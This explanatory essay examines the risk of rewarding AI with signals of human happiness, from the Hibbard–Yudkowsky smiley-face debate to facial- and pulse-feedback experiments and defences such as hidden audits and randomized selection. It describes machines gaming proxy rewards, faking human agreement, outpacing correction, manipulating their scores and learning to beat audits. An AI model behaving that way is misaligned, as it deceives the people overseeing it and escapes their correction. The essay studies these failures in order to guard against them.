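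Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to use expressions of happiness to guide machines more intelligent than people, which could do more harm than a program that selects videos. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving these machines emotions instead of laws. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what the simple machines had learned into more intelligent ones as basic values, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors' programs predict prices.

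Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the idea in a book chapter he circulated in 2006. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes the main passage. Yudkowsky asked whether a neural network that had learned to recognise smiles would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

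The argument needs five premises:

1. The machine's reward comes from a recogniser that learned from examples what happiness looks like.
2. The recogniser gives high scores to some things that are not happy people.
3. The machine can produce those things more easily than it can make people happy.
4. The machine pursues the reward even if it can work out what its designers meant.
5. Nobody can correct it in time.

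Hibbard's 2001 design includes a learned recogniser, so the dispute was mostly about whether it would make mistakes such as taking tiny smiley faces for human ones. In an email about Yudkowsky's draft, Hibbard (2006) replied that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine could also build a recogniser that was better than any human and would not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* he added that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself, because the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a drawing from a face.

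In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answered that telling two images apart is easy, but deciding which of them should count as a smile is not. A huge number of different rules can fit the same training examples, so training on human smiles, frowns, cats and boats does not determine how the recogniser will classify a molecular smiley face. He illustrated this with a story about a neural network trained to detect tanks in photographs. It did perfectly on photographs the researchers had held back from training but failed the army's own tests, because the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said the story may not be true, so it is an illustration of the problem and not evidence for it.

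Hibbard is right that tiny smiley faces are a poor example, because designers who had thought of them could train the recogniser not to count them as smiles. But the argument needs only one mistake that the designers haven't thought of. Image classifiers have since made confident errors on pictures altered to mislead them, which supports the premise that a recogniser would have some such weakness. It doesn't show that a much better recogniser would still have a weakness large enough to matter.

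The supposed contradiction is less of a problem for Yudkowsky than Hibbard suggests. In the 2001 proposal, relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness, and engineers then fix the resulting recogniser in place to reward a later machine. That machine could be far more intelligent than the recogniser, so it might be able to distinguish a drawing from a person and still receive a reward for making the drawing.

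Whether it would then make the drawing depends on whether intelligence changes a machine's goals. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, because goals are separate from intelligence. If he is right, such a machine also need not adopt its designers' intentions just because it understands them.

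Hibbard's main change was to make correction possible. In a 2004 paper, which he quotes in the same email, he proposed that the machine should keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement or disagreement. People could then reject molecular smiley faces as soon as they appeared. This is an improvement if the machine acts slowly and cannot interfere with the people judging it.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that the correction would come too late. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can teach it that they are wrong. Once it is powerful enough to make them, the reward from a vast number of smiley faces would far outweigh the disapproval of a few people. *Magical Categories* adds that the machine could also fake agreement by making things that its recogniser classifies as people saying yes.

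This reply assumes the machine becomes powerful before anyone notices a smaller version of the mistake. If its abilities grew gradually, people might see it collecting pictures of smiles and stop it. Research on facial muscles cannot settle how quickly a machine would gain power or how easily it could make molecular smiley faces.

#### Bostrom's frozen smiles

In Bostrom's version, the machine can fail even if the recogniser makes no mistakes. Programmers give it the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses people's facial muscles into permanent smiles. According to commentary published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, the goal sounds harmless because programmers imagine a machine that tells jokes. Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation: the machine achieves the stated goal in a way its designers did not foresee. *Magical Categories* ends with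 a similar case, in which the recogniser accepts only real human smiles and the machine wires people's faces into position.

This argument requires that people can produce real smiles without happiness, not that the recogniser is faulty. The evidence for this is good, since people smile out of politeness, for photographs, and when electrical stimulation contracts the zygomaticus. As before, the machine must also be able to reach people's faces, and freezing them in a smile must be easier than making people laugh.

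The argument applies directly to a machine that maximises smiles, but less directly to Hibbard's proposal, which also uses voices and body language. A good recogniser might detect that someone with a frozen smile was screaming. The machine would then have to control the voice and body too. That is harder, but the basic problem is the same, because all three are outward signs of happiness that can occur without it.

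*Superintelligence 12* also mentions that a machine might change people's brain chemistry to make them smile. If this made them feel real pleasure, the smile would be an accurate sign of it. The problem would be that people want other things besides pleasure, and a better measure of feeling would not fix this.

### Systems that learned from faces and bodies

Researchers have built learning systems that use people's reactions, though these are much less powerful than the machines in these arguments. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) hoped that such feedback would make AI safer. In *Learning via social awareness*, they argue that a system motivated by people's visible satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests.

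The researchers started with a program that draws simple sketches of objects and animals. In a pilot test with 7 people and 30 sketches, quality ratings correlated positively with contentment (.58) and amusement (.55) on viewers' faces, and negatively with concentration (−.58) and sadness (−.41). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches through webcams. They trained one network to predict the reactions and another to adjust the drawing program to raise predicted contentment and amusement and lower predicted concentration and sadness.

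In a test with 76 new viewers, all four expressions changed in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant. The t values (2.31 and −2.01) imply differences of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and neither would remain significant after correction for testing four expressions.

The evidence from people's choices is stronger, and it is a useful check because it does not depend on facial expressions. In a separate test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the adjusted program's version 2,843 times (62 per cent) and the original's 1,770 times (38 per cent). This shows that people thought the adjusted program's sketches were better, but not whether they felt better while looking at them.

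Some of the extra amusement could have come from viewers imitating the drawings, because the adjusted program tended to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. The researchers noticed that viewers also smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures and at their own faces on the screen. One smiled broadly at a sketch no better than a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen (r = .25), so the same sketch could seem better if it was shown earlier.

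Jaques and colleagues also describe an earlier project by Gordon and colleagues, in which a robot tutor received rewards when children's faces showed pleasure and engagement. This is closer to Hibbard's idea because the robot responded to the children's own faces. The aim was to keep the children engaged, which is not the same as making them happy or helping them learn.

#### Rewarding a calm pulse

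McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used a bodily signal to teach a simulated car to drive. They recorded the pulse in the fingers of four people as each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes. The pulse becomes weaker when sympathetic nerves divert blood away from the skin, as they do when a person is startled or anxious. A neural network learned to predict the strength of the pulse from the view through the windscreen. The researchers then trained the car with a combined reward:

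reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

The car received a task reward for speed, distance from the start or reaching a goal, and a large penalty for crashing. With a λ of 1, it learned only from the task. Intermediate values, such as 0.25, made it learn faster and drive longer before crashing. McDuff and Kapoor show these improvements as learning curves, averaged over 10 training runs, and do not give an overall percentage. The pulse network also helped more than a simple reward for staying away from walls, so it had apparently learned something about danger beyond distance from walls.

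When the reward came mostly from the predicted pulse, the car stayed safe by barely moving. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, because a car that stands still easily avoids stress but makes no progress.

The pulse signal reflects arousal more than valence, so the same system would also avoid an exhilarating ride that a passenger enjoyed. The four drivers reported how stressful they found the task, but nobody rode in the car after training or rated how its driving felt. The experiment therefore provides evidence about safer learning in a simulation, but not about whether the system makes people feel better.

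#### Learning what people want from their faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a system could learn from people's reactions which outcomes they wanted. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers tied their pay to the taxi's score, but said only that they were recording reactions for research.

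To see how much the faces revealed, six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three kinds of event by value. Their agreement with the true order averaged only .21 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance, though one researcher reached .57. A neural network trained on the recordings also ranked the events better than chance in new recordings of the same people.

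The researchers then tried the network with 10 new people, using their reactions to improve the taxi's driving as they watched. In 9 of the 10 sessions, the taxi earned more than it would have by moving at random, which is a low standard. In 7, the system ended up giving the highest probability to a set of values that would lead to the best driving. In another test, 14 people from the original group watched a robot sort rubbish. The system's ranking of eight sorting attempts agreed fairly well with their true values (.70).

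Cui and colleagues trained the system to identify payoffs, not feelings, and nobody rated how pleasant the sessions were. Someone could frown at a parked car because of the lost money, surprise, or the effort of following the taxi. In any of these cases, the frown could help the system rank the events without being a good measure of displeasure.

#### One proxy on top of another

The sketching program and the simulated car maximized a prediction of the signal instead of the signal, which adds another source of error. If the prediction correlates .5 with a person's smile, and the smile correlates .5 with feeling, the prediction may correlate only .25 with feeling, assuming the errors are unrelated. An optimizer can also raise the prediction without changing the smile or the feeling.

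*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a model trained to predict which answers are good can learn to reward a feature that merely tends to accompany good answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores will then produce longer answers that are no better. A model that predicts enjoyment of comedy videos might similarly learn to reward recorded laughter.

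The same paper distinguishes this from deliberate manipulation of the score, which was not expected in its experiments because the 2022 models were not powerful enough. It warned that more capable systems might manipulate their scores and that its results might then no longer hold.

### Defences and shared weaknesses

Adding another measure can help, depending on how the scores are combined. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several metrics leads to similar problems. Suppose the company in the worked example adds a second measure that also correlates .5 with feeling but has independent random errors. A different trick, also present in one video in 1,000, adds 5 to the second score. About 20 of 10,000 videos now contain at least one of the tricks.

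If the company averages the two scores, a trick still adds 2.5 points to the average, and a video with a trick nearly always wins. If it ranks each video by the lower of its two scores, a trick that affects only one measure helps much less. The best video with a trick would then score about 1.9 on average, and the best video without one about 2.8. The winner would usually be an ordinary video that improved feeling by more than 2.

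Taking the lower of the two scores does not help if the same trick raises both. If two independent tricks each occur in one video in 1,000, they will occur together in about one in a million, so a set of 10,000 videos has about a 1 per cent chance of containing both in the same video. But if a request to say "cheese" raises both scores and occurs in one video in 1,000, about 10 videos in that set will have two misleading scores.

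Cheek electrodes, smart glasses and phone cameras all respond to a posed smile, so agreement between them mostly confirms that the person smiled. The startle blink would add more information because it is harder to fake, but craving can make both the blink and the brow respond as they do to something pleasant. A company selling cigarettes or gambling could therefore get favourable readings from both measures without giving people much pleasure.

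#### Hidden audits and self-report

An audit uses a measure that was not used for selection. For example, the company might choose videos by facial score and then ask a separate group of viewers how they felt. In the worked example, checking 100 random videos would find no examples of the trick 90 per cent of the time. Checking the 100 top-scoring videos would find nearly all 10, because the trick raises their scores. Audits should therefore concentrate on the top-scoring results, which people are also most tempted to trust.

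An audit loses its value if the optimizer can learn from it. A company that keeps generating videos until one passes is selecting for the audit as well as the facial score, and will eventually find videos that do well on both for the wrong reasons. The company could slow this down by hiding the audit from the optimizer, changing the questions and using new viewers. It can still tell viewers what it is measuring and ask for their consent. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use a system like theirs without people's consent to make advertisements or political messages more persuasive.

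Self-report is the obvious way to check facial signals because people can say that they smiled out of politeness or were concentrating. But ratings and expressions can be wrong in the same way, as when people infer from their own smiles that they are happy. A system that controls when people answer could also inflate ratings by asking just after the best moment of a dull film. Ratings given the next day, or people's choices about whether to keep watching, would be harder to influence this way, though a choice to keep watching may reflect wanting the film more than liking it.

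#### Limiting what a system can do

*Embedded Agency* points out that typical options avoid the problems that appear when an optimizer searches too hard. The company could apply this by choosing at random from the top 1 per cent of its 10,000 videos instead of always taking the top scorer. About 10 of those 100 videos would use the trick, and the average gain in feeling would be about 1.2, compared with 0.8 for the top scorer. If there were no tricks, choosing at random would produce a smaller gain than the top scorer, which would then improve feeling by 1.9. The best cut-off depends on how common tricks are, which the company may not know.

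Restricting a system's actions can rule out the worst tricks. The sketching program could change only its drawings, so it could not act directly on anyone's facial muscles. But it could still draw smiling cats, because a restriction blocks only the routes that designers have thought to exclude. Restrictions also work only if the system cannot get around them, an assumption that Yudkowsky and Bostrom reject for very powerful machines.

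Another option is to treat a smile as evidence of what someone wants instead of as the reward. The taxi system used faces to estimate which events people valued and then tried to bring those events about. Once it had concluded that people wanted it to pick up passengers, making them smile by other means would not have earned it any reward. A mistaken estimate would still lead it to pursue the wrong goal, and Cui and colleagues note that people could change their expressions on purpose to manipulate it. If the system kept learning and could influence people's faces, it might also produce misleading evidence. This design therefore still needs limits on what the system can do to the people it watches.
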